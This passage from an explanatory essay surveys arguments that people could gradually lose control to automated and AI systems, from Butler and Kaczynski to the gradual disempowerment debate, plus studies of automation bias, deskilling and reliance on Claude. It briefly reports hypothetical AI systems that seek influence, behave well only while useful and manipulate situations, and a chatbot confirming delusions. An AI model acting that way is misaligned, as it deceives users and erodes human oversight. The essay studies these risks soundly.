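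Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the passage to a much wider audience. He came across it in 1998 in a preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and reprinted it in his 2000 *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us*, as the part of the book that troubled him most. He condemned the bombings but saw some merit in the reasoning.

In this version, each handover improves the decision, so people can be right at every step and still end up stuck. The Skolt herders, by contrast, might have kept their sleds if they had foreseen the results. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that machines do everything better. If doctors remain better at some discharge decisions, the hospital has a practical reason to keep their skills up.

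Joy also reprinted the next part of Kaczynski's passage, which covers the case where humans keep control. Kaczynski expected that a tiny elite would then control the large systems and have no need for anyone else's work. So even a guarantee that humans stay in charge would not settle which people have that control.

### The AI safety versions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more specific cause for the drift in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Machine learning is good at pursuing measurable goals, which are often poor substitutes for what people want. A system could cut reported crime without preventing crime, or make someone feel certain without telling them anything true. As society relied more on such systems, people would find it harder to notice the gap and correct it. The essay also describes a more sudden failure, in which training produces systems that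 seek influence, behave well while that serves them, and then fail together during a crisis.

The research project AI Impacts lays out a related argument in numbered steps, which makes it easier to see where to disagree. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
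2. People will therefore probably give them most decisions, where competence matters.
3. AI systems will often also be able to take decisions that nobody meant to give them, by manipulating situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans don't control the future, it will be bad by human values.

The first premise is an empirical prediction that people can check for one kind of decision at a time. AI Impacts adds that being cheaper or faster might be enough, so a hospital could hand discharges to a program that is no better than its doctors. The second premise is also empirical, but it is as much about institutions as machines. Countries keep juries, for example, without believing that twelve strangers are the most competent people available. The third premise is also empirical, and it requires a different kind of system, one that acts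 to gain decisions for itself. Ruth's discharge program doesn't do this, but the conclusion could follow without this premise if the second were true.

The fourth premise is partly empirical and partly about what "control" means. The main counterargument on the page is that having far superior software doesn't generally seem to disempower people, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. For example, a satnav picks every turn on the way to a destination the driver has chosen. This suggests that the number of decisions matters less than who sets the aims and can change them. Winner and Christiano would answer that people lose control over the aims.

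The last premise combines a factual prediction about how AI systems would treat people with a value judgment about that treatment. People could agree on the prediction and still disagree about whether a comfortable life without control, like that of Butler's contented domestic animals, is a bad one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues in its passage on "erosion of control" that competition pushes people to hand decisions to AI. A manager who would rather not rely on AI falls behind rivals who do, and businesses run by AI then set a pace that only more AI can match. Eventually people lose the skills to take over again, and stopping the systems would cut off their livelihoods. Armies face the same pressure from other armies. In this account, people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Kulveit and co-authors describe a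 similar process in their thesis of gradual disempowerment, published the same year.

The passage contains no data on how strong this pressure is, and it surely varies. A trading firm that refuses to automate may lose its business within months, but Ruth's hospital may have no rival within fifty miles. Competition can also favour human decision-makers if enough patients choose the hospital that promises them a doctor.

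### How the versions differ

| Version | What drives each step | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Where it becomes irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Desire for better machines | No | When people can't bring themselves to destroy the machines |
| Wiener | Speed and complexity | No | When the machine acts before anyone knows it should stop |
| Weizenbaum | Convenience, and treating judgment as calculation | No | When removing the computer would wreck the organisation |
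| Winner | Complexity, as each technology requires others | No | Gradually, as commitments build up and goals change |
| Kaczynski | Better results, then complexity | No | When switching off would amount to suicide |
| Christiano | Pursuit of measurable goals | Not at first, though some AI systems might | When people can't notice and correct the errors |
| AI Impacts | Greater competence, lower cost or speed | AI systems might, under premise three | Not specified |
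| Hendrycks and colleagues | Competition | No | When people lack the skills to take over and stopping would cost them their livelihoods |

Who could stop relying on automated systems depends on why people rely on them. If the reason is convenience, a single hospital can go back to setting its own dates and accept the extra work. If the reason is competition, a firm that stops alone loses to its rivals, so it needs a rule that binds them too. If the reason is complexity, stopping is harder still, because even if everyone agreed to stop, they might not know how to do it safely.

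Almost none of these writers thinks anyone is plotting the outcome, so critics can't refute the warnings by pointing out that nobody wants it. Without a plot to point to, people who give the warnings need evidence about skills, costs and remaining alternatives. They are vaguest about how anyone would know that the point of no return was close, which is what a hospital board would most need to know.

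### What became of the early predictions

Wiener declined to guess when a machine would play master-level chess, but his friends expected it within 10 to 25 years. It took roughly 23, according to a note in an annotated edition of his article. His own forecasts about work were less accurate. In an old press report on the blog Afflictor, he predicted that robot factories would become established within 10 or 20 years. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he also predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. Factories did automate, but over many decades, and millions of people still do repetitive work in them.

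Weizenbaum wanted scientists to reject work with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. His example, as the education writer Stephen Downes recounts on his website, was automatic speech recognition, which now runs on ordinary phones and would be very hard to get rid of. It also makes recorded calls easier to search and gives deaf people captions, so his rule would have prevented considerable benefits along with any harm.

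Butler suggested that watches might drive clocks to extinction, which hasn't happened. He gave no date for machine supremacy, so nobody can show that this prediction was wrong. He was right that people would come to depend on machines they couldn't safely switch off. Cities have relied on electricity for about a century, yet people still decide how to build and run the grid. Supporters of automation can fairly cite this as evidence that dependence doesn't have to lead to a loss of control. But it is weaker evidence about automated decision systems, because for most of that time the grid supplied power while people made the decisions.

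## Could many sensible handovers add up to a loss of control?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people. Electricity replaced a great deal of human muscle, but power companies still needed workers and customers, and governments still needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems come to do nearly everything people do, more cheaply, that need goes away. People could then lose their influence over economies, states and cultures, even if every handover looked sensible to whoever made it.

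Earlier writers had warned that competition and convenience would push people to hand over decisions. Kulveit and colleagues add an account of what has protected people so far. Some of the protection is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The rest comes from institutions' dependence on people. A government that lets its workers starve soon has nothing to tax, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

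Dependence has never guaranteed good treatment, though. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved people and gave them no say. Most rich countries also support people whose work they don't depend on, such as pensioners and people too ill to work. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises the related concern that the argument assumes institutions serve people well enough today for people to correct them. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. They could also reply that pensioners vote and have working children, so their treatment doesn't show what would happen if nearly everyone were in their position.

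### The economy, the state and culture

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. The people who make goods are therefore largely the same people who buy them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which reaches a customer through the work of farmers, shippers and baristas. The customer can afford it mainly because she has a job too.

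Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI might take over that other work too. Besides the competitive pressure that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, firms would have a reason to switch because payroll taxes and safety rules apply to human workers but not to software. Expecting the switch also speeds it up. If junior doctors think a program will soon set every discharge date, few will bother to learn how, and the hospital will have another reason to rely on the program.

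The authors distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Early prosperity doesn't rule out either one. In the authors' simplified model, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

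*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which labour income can survive even as the share of tasks open to machines approaches 100%. In its main example, labour income near full automation depends on the product of two quantities, roughly how much work still needs people and how productive the rest of the economy makes that work. If the first fell from 50 to 5 while the second grew twentyfold, total pay would double. That would be good news about absolute disempowerment, but it is compatible with relative disempowerment. If the whole economy grew a hundredfold over the same period, workers' share of it would shrink to a fiftieth of its original size.

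States have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff government offices. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed rulers to extend schooling and political rights. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." If most tax came from AI companies, a government would have less reason to educate its citizens, who would then have even less to contribute. Automating the police and army would also remove people who can refuse orders.

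The closest existing cases are rentier states, which live mostly off oil or other resources. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue for taxing AI early, before governments lose the incentive to look after people. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on free health care and public jobs for citizens. But Saudi citizens have no national elections, and a comfortable population with little say is roughly what relative disempowerment would look like. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, but it tests only part of the argument, because it was a democracy before it found the oil and Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

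Ideas have also depended on people to survive. A belief that ruined the community holding it tended to die out with that community, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can now write, select and pass on stories and arguments, so they might keep an idea in circulation whether or not it benefits people. As more people get their news and company from these systems, avoiding them also becomes more isolating.

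Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in training data. Models from other companies can now adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, which is the kind of selection Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

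Losing influence over culture might even be pleasant. The paper compares it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

### How one loss speeds the others

People usually expect these three systems to correct each other. If wages fall, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would then depend on the government for their living just as it stopped depending on them. Similarly, a state that protects people from AI propaganda gains power over what they read.

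Suppose hospitals across Ruth's country replace most of their nurses with software. The nurses lose their wages and their power to strike. The government taxes the software companies to pay the nurses an income, so its budget depends on those companies doing well. The companies spend some of their profits on lobbying and on advertising automated care, and patients who grew up with such care find it normal. By the time somebody proposes bringing the nurses back, the companies, the treasury and much of the public oppose it, even though nobody set out to take power from nurses or patients.

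In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the authors understate their case, writes that this scenario does not require AI systems to disobey, misunderstand their instructions, revolt or conspire. He adds his own assumption that competition will also lead people to let the systems act without approval. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an earlier stage, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone even though the teams' work reflects human values less well.

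In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but said he was "very far from convinced". He asked when humans were ever in control. He also thought AI systems in China and America were unlikely to collude, so checks and balances would probably last. Mowshowitz answered that the argument involves no collusion, and that competition among AI systems makes the problem worse by pushing people to hand over more.

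Cowen's question about control is harder to dismiss, because nobody has ever steered a whole civilisation, so people have no such control to lose. But institutions have needed people in order to run, and those that failed people badly enough have tended to break down or change. That pressure could weaken if automated systems did the work instead, even if nobody had ever been in control.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a more specific way this could happen in government. AI systems that choose which information gets attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow problems. Governments keep moving money and experts to the latest crisis until they lose the ability to plan ahead. Automated systems go on applying the values somebody gave them years earlier, and too few people remain who could revise them. In the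 hospital example, managers would move the analysts who check the discharge program to the flu outbreak every winter, until one year the hospital stops replacing them.

In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a formal way to contest decisions. The simulated institutions don't exist yet, and the timelines depend on how strongly Sahoo assumes the three effects reinforce each other, an assumption a sceptic would doubt.

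### Would a few people stay in charge?

The researcher Tom Davidson agrees with parts of the thesis, including the point about harmful ideas, but doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions rely on either misaligned AI (systems that don't do what people want) or power concentrating in a few humans. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those disasters.

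Davidson points out that when wages disappear, the income goes to the machines' owners, who are people. Their AI advisers could invest it. If AI systems earned wages of their own, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also decide which films and ideas sold. They could see when AI content was harming their neighbours, and copy the neighbours who were doing well.

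He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power without noticing, since truthful AI advisers would warn them. Only a few dozen people hold these positions, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Because the process is slow, he thinks people could also understand it better and respond as it unfolds.

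This wouldn't reassure Ruth much, since a few dozen people in control would be much like the tiny elite Kaczynski expected. Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way and considers it a serious risk. His objection is about who would end up with the power, and therefore which safeguards would help, but the feared outcome for most people looks much the same.

In comments on the post, Kulveit replied that capital protects its owners only as long as a state enforces their property rights. Davidson asked why that would matter more than it does today, when property already depends entirely on the state. Another commenter answered that someone who loses her savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might. The logic seems right to me, but it shows only that people would be more vulnerable, not that anyone would take their property.

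Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy, who before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also imagines a later stage in which land or energy is scarce and a government starts to ask why a few dozen people should have an acre that could power millions of artificial minds. But he told Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep collecting a small share forever. He still puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%, which is a personal judgement rather than a calculation.

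Taxing AI companies has the same weakness as owning them, because both rely on the state. Kulveit added that income can arrive in someone's name without giving them control over it. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money.

Kulveit objected that culture gives buyers many of their tastes, so they don't come to the market with fixed ones. He pointed to anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with hardly any money, which he said influence right-wing political debate in America. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems producing culture, so they would keep control of that influence too. But how the systems affect culture would depend on what their owners want. A company that earns money from attention may fully control its system and still use it to make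 people's tastes worse.

They also disagree about whom a government's AI would obey. Kulveit expects it to serve the institution, with officials approving whatever it recommends. He says an AI that served the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and that both the state and its citizens would resist this. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't notice they were losing power and change the AI's goals.

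Davidson made the best case he could against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, with hundreds of people who would all have to agree. They have no urgent reason to stop because none of them expects to die. They come to believe whatever justifies their choices, and customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. Countries can't check each other's systems, because an AI inspector would need to see secret training data and would itself have to be inspected before anyone trusted it. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought leaders would want truthful advice and could get it.

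### Did kings lose power gradually?

Kulveit used the British monarchy to show that formal authority can outlast real power. A commenter objected that kings lost their power through violence. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne after defying Parliament, and the American colonies won independence by war. The commenter argued that after French revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI, British kings had good reason to give up their remaining power peacefully. On this reading, the closer parallel is a few violent AI takeovers followed by peaceful surrenders elsewhere.

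The same commenter suggested that persuasion also played a part, because many of the best writers were commoners, and aristocrats who read them sometimes came to agree that ordinary people should have more power. Another commenter noted that medieval kings had always depended on their nobles, so they had less power to lose than their titles implied.

The Crown lost its power partly through violence. But no British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, and much of the Crown's remaining influence faded over the next two centuries without another civil war. The case supports Kulveit's claim that a ruler can keep the title after losing the power. It gives much less support to the idea that rulers lose power without noticing, because Charles I knew his power was under threat and fought to keep it.

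### Would a peaceful loss be bad?

The aristocracy's decline was good for most people, and someone could say the same about humans losing relative power to AI, provided it happened peacefully. Growth can make both humans and AI systems richer, and retired people already live well on savings. The law also usually protects individuals, even though each is far weaker than the rest of society. If some AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, their gains would count as well.

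Davidson argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly allows that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, a patient who wants to get home safely may not care who picks the discharge date.

Duvenaud answers that people should decide. If they think it over and choose to leave most of the universe to other minds, he has no objection. He fears that competition will instead push them into a future nobody wanted. The comparison with retired people also falls short, because pensions are protected by laws enforced by humans who are still useful to the economy and the state. Whether a peaceful loss of control would stay peaceful depends partly on whether people could reverse it if it went badly.

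### Dependence and permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish dependence from permanent disempowerment, which occurs only if humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and has no realistic way to get it back. Depending on a system, delegating to it for a time, or losing control for a limited period isn't enough. Even a loss of power that looks final can sometimes be reversed, as when Charles II took back the throne eleven years after his father's execution.

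On this account, the argument needs separate evidence that people are transferring important decisions, that this is eroding their influence, and that the ways of restoring it are disappearing for good. Evidence that people are transferring decisions doesn't establish that the loss of influence is permanent. Even if they failed to regain it by a certain date, that wouldn't prove that recovery was impossible.

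If no doctor in Ruth's hospital can set a discharge date, the hospital depends on its program, but it could still hire a doctor from elsewhere or send its own to train. If every hospital had stopped setting dates by hand and the medical schools no longer taught it, recovery would take years. The loss would be permanent only if people could no longer rebuild the training, perhaps because whoever controlled the money and the law would never allow it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss they fear as "effectively irreversible", and this is the part of their thesis with the least evidence.

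Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that warnings about a gradual loss of control leave out most of what might interrupt the process. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, while real societies also push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so Jedlička expects their paths to diverge instead of leading to one global outcome.

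These examples support both sides. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges. The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI, but they had bargaining power because the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect this protection to disappear. People may therefore have their best chance of resisting while employers and governments still depend on them.

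### What would count as evidence?

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much popular culture they produce. They also suggest measuring how complex laws have become, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them. They admit that nobody knows how to tell useful assistance from a harmful loss of influence, or where the tipping points are. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still calls for a formal definition and methods of detection. Duvenaud has described plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, but they present it as a concept and don't calibrate it.

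| What to watch | Would support the thesis | Would count against it | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | A long fall as AI spreads | A stable share, or a fall that leaves people's influence intact | Yes, but it doesn't show who holds power |
| How governments treat people who neither work nor own capital | Rights and services shrink as these people's taxes stop mattering | Rights and services hold up for decades | Not under mass automation, which hasn't happened |
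| Owners' and officials' power over their AI systems | They approve whatever the systems recommend | They regularly overrule the systems and get their way | Not in any standard way across society |
| Attempts to take decisions back | They fail even with strong public support | They succeed at a cost people will accept | Only in individual cases |

A falling labour share would fit Davidson's view as well as Kulveit's, since both expect wages to matter less. To tell the two views apart, someone would have to find out whether the people who own or run AI systems can still make them do something unprofitable. A hospital board could test this now by ordering its program to give every patient over 75 an extra day in bed, then checking a month later whether those patients had stayed the extra day.

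## Does relying on machines weaken human judgement?

A hospital board can change its discharge program to keep older patients an extra day, but only if somebody still suspects that the program's dates are wrong. People who make slippery-slope arguments about automation usually assume that this suspicion fades. They expect users to check the machine at first, then check less, then forget how to do the task themselves. Researchers have tested some of these steps, mostly on doctors.

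### Following a machine into a mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead to two kinds of mistake. Ruth's doctor might accept the program's recommendation to discharge her on Thursday although the nursing notes mention a fall on Wednesday. The doctor might also overlook a bad blood result because the program raised no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both kinds of mistake among people using older automated systems in aviation and monitoring work. It adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

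To measure automation bias, researchers need cases where they know the right answer and the machine gives a wrong one. The result depends heavily on what they count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. Across 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which gives an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate must have been higher when it was wrong. Time pressure didn't make switches to a wrong answer more common, though it seemed to make the errors worse.

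*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of AI in diagnosis, describes a much larger effect. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it doesn't show how many patients are harmed as a result.

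A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service caught a median of 71% of certain cancers when they worked alone. They caught 39% when they used an AI that failed to mark those cancers.

People may follow a machine's bad advice partly because they defer to experts in general. When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, it lowered their accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Some junior doctors have always followed mistaken consultants. But a consultant usually misleads one ward at a time, while a popular program could repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals.

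Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received AI suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

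Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested members of the public on puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation either way. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on roughly half the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. They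 also rated their confidence 11.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than people working alone did.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt a machine's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. The 79.8% figure probably overstates the harm, because many of those who followed the chatbot would have made a mistake anyway. More than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm from the bad advice.

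A supporter of automation could also point out that people did better with this chatbot than without it. If it is right half the time, their average score is about 51%. The break-even point comes from solving

71.0 × p + 31.5 × (1 − p) = 45.8

where p is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right. The answer is about 0.36, so a chatbot that was wrong on six puzzles out of ten would still have helped slightly. This assumes that people would trust it just as much however often it failed, and it applies only to puzzles chosen to fool people. On questions that people usually get right, bad advice has much more to spoil.

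Following advice from a machine that is usually right can therefore be sensible, as Shaw and Nave accept. The worry is that people don't become suspicious when it is wrong. A second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle, and they followed wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72% and 75%). In a third, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced this only partly, if at all. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's mistakes, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

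### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. To detect it, researchers have to test people without the machine they have been using, ideally alongside a similar group who never used it.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

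Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used the tool on some days but not others, so the same 19 doctors kept doing some examinations unaided. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without the tool, they found them in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

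That is a large and very rapid fall for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of the tool left the doctors less motivated and less focused when they had to look without it. The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, soon became a standard example of AI damaging expertise.

But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI or not, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. In a commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025)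 also notes the missing times and argues that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after the statistical adjustments.

The results on AI days add to the doubt about deskilling. With the tool switched on, the centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before they had it. In pooled trials that Zhou cites, such tools raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. The Polish tool may have made up for only part of the lost skill, or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, which would explain some of the apparent deskilling. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

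A Norwegian trial later found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
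|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the tool. After the tool was removed, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction.

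Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, helped produce both the main evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy and the main evidence that it doesn't last. A hospital that alternates between AI and unaided work might have more to worry about than one that has to stop using AI altogether, which is the opposite of what most people who warn of a slippery slope would expect.

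### What 1.5 million conversations show

Doctors use AI on tasks with a right answer, but many people also ask chatbots personal questions whose answers can't be checked, such as whether to leave a partner or what to write to an estranged brother. *Who's in Charge?*, which Anthropic and University of Toronto researchers released in January 2026, is the largest attempt so far to study this kind of reliance. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the team had a stake on both sides of the question.

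The researchers examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They call it potential because transcripts rarely show what someone truly values or does next. Other Claude models screened the conversations and rated each from "none" to "severe".

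| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | about 1 in 6,000 |

According to Anthropic's summary, mild cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential (nearer 9.5% in the summary's chart), compared with under 1% for software development. These percentages include moderate cases, so they aren't directly comparable with the severe rates in the table.

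In one pattern, users asked Claude what to say to someone they were attracted to, sent its wording almost unchanged, and came straight back for the next line. Claude also told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". Anthropic notes that users mostly asked for this help and seldom pushed back, so Claude wasn't steering them against their will. That fits Kaczynski's expectation that people would hand over decisions without any machine seizing them.

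Users who pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. Approval fell below average where users appeared to have acted on Claude's words or moral verdicts, often with regret. It stayed above average where they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Approval ratings are therefore a poor way to identify users who have been misled without realising it.

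The rated conversations also show a rise in moderate and severe potential between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. People may have been growing more dependent, but they may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, complaints about them would also have become rarer, so personal conversations would make up more of the sample. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

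A classifier that reads single conversations can't show lasting harm. It doesn't follow people over time, and it has no comparison group of similar people who asked a friend, a priest or an astrologer instead. That comparison matters because friends also confirm many false suspicions about people's partners. The researchers found signs that users had acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted actions in 0.018%, but they could count only what users typed. Their count would miss someone who ended a good marriage on Claude's advice and never mentioned it again, and it could include someone who complained about a message but reconciled with the recipient the next day.

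The ratings are also approximate. The researchers report that over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has four levels, so Claude could rate a case "severe" that a person would call moderate. Because severe cases are so rare, small errors could change their rates considerably.

### People also reject good advice

People do not always trust machines too much, which makes a slide into over-reliance harder to predict. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which people could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. They later found that people were much more willing to use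 an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the doctors gained so little from access, but suggested explanations are that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or that they wrote poor prompts.

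Distrust of a machine after it makes a mistake could stop people from relying on it more and more. If the discharge program sends one patient home with an undiagnosed infection, the ward may ignore the program for months, even when it is right. That keeps the doctors in practice at setting discharge dates but might harm other patients. A ward can also give up a tool for good reasons. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a colonoscopy AI for three months, found no improvement in detection, and stopped using it.

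The same doctor might show both tendencies. She may accept the program's answers without checking them while it seems reliable, then refuse to trust it at all after one memorable failure. She needs a sense of which cases the program gets wrong, but doctors rarely get the feedback that would teach them this.

### When does a lost skill matter?

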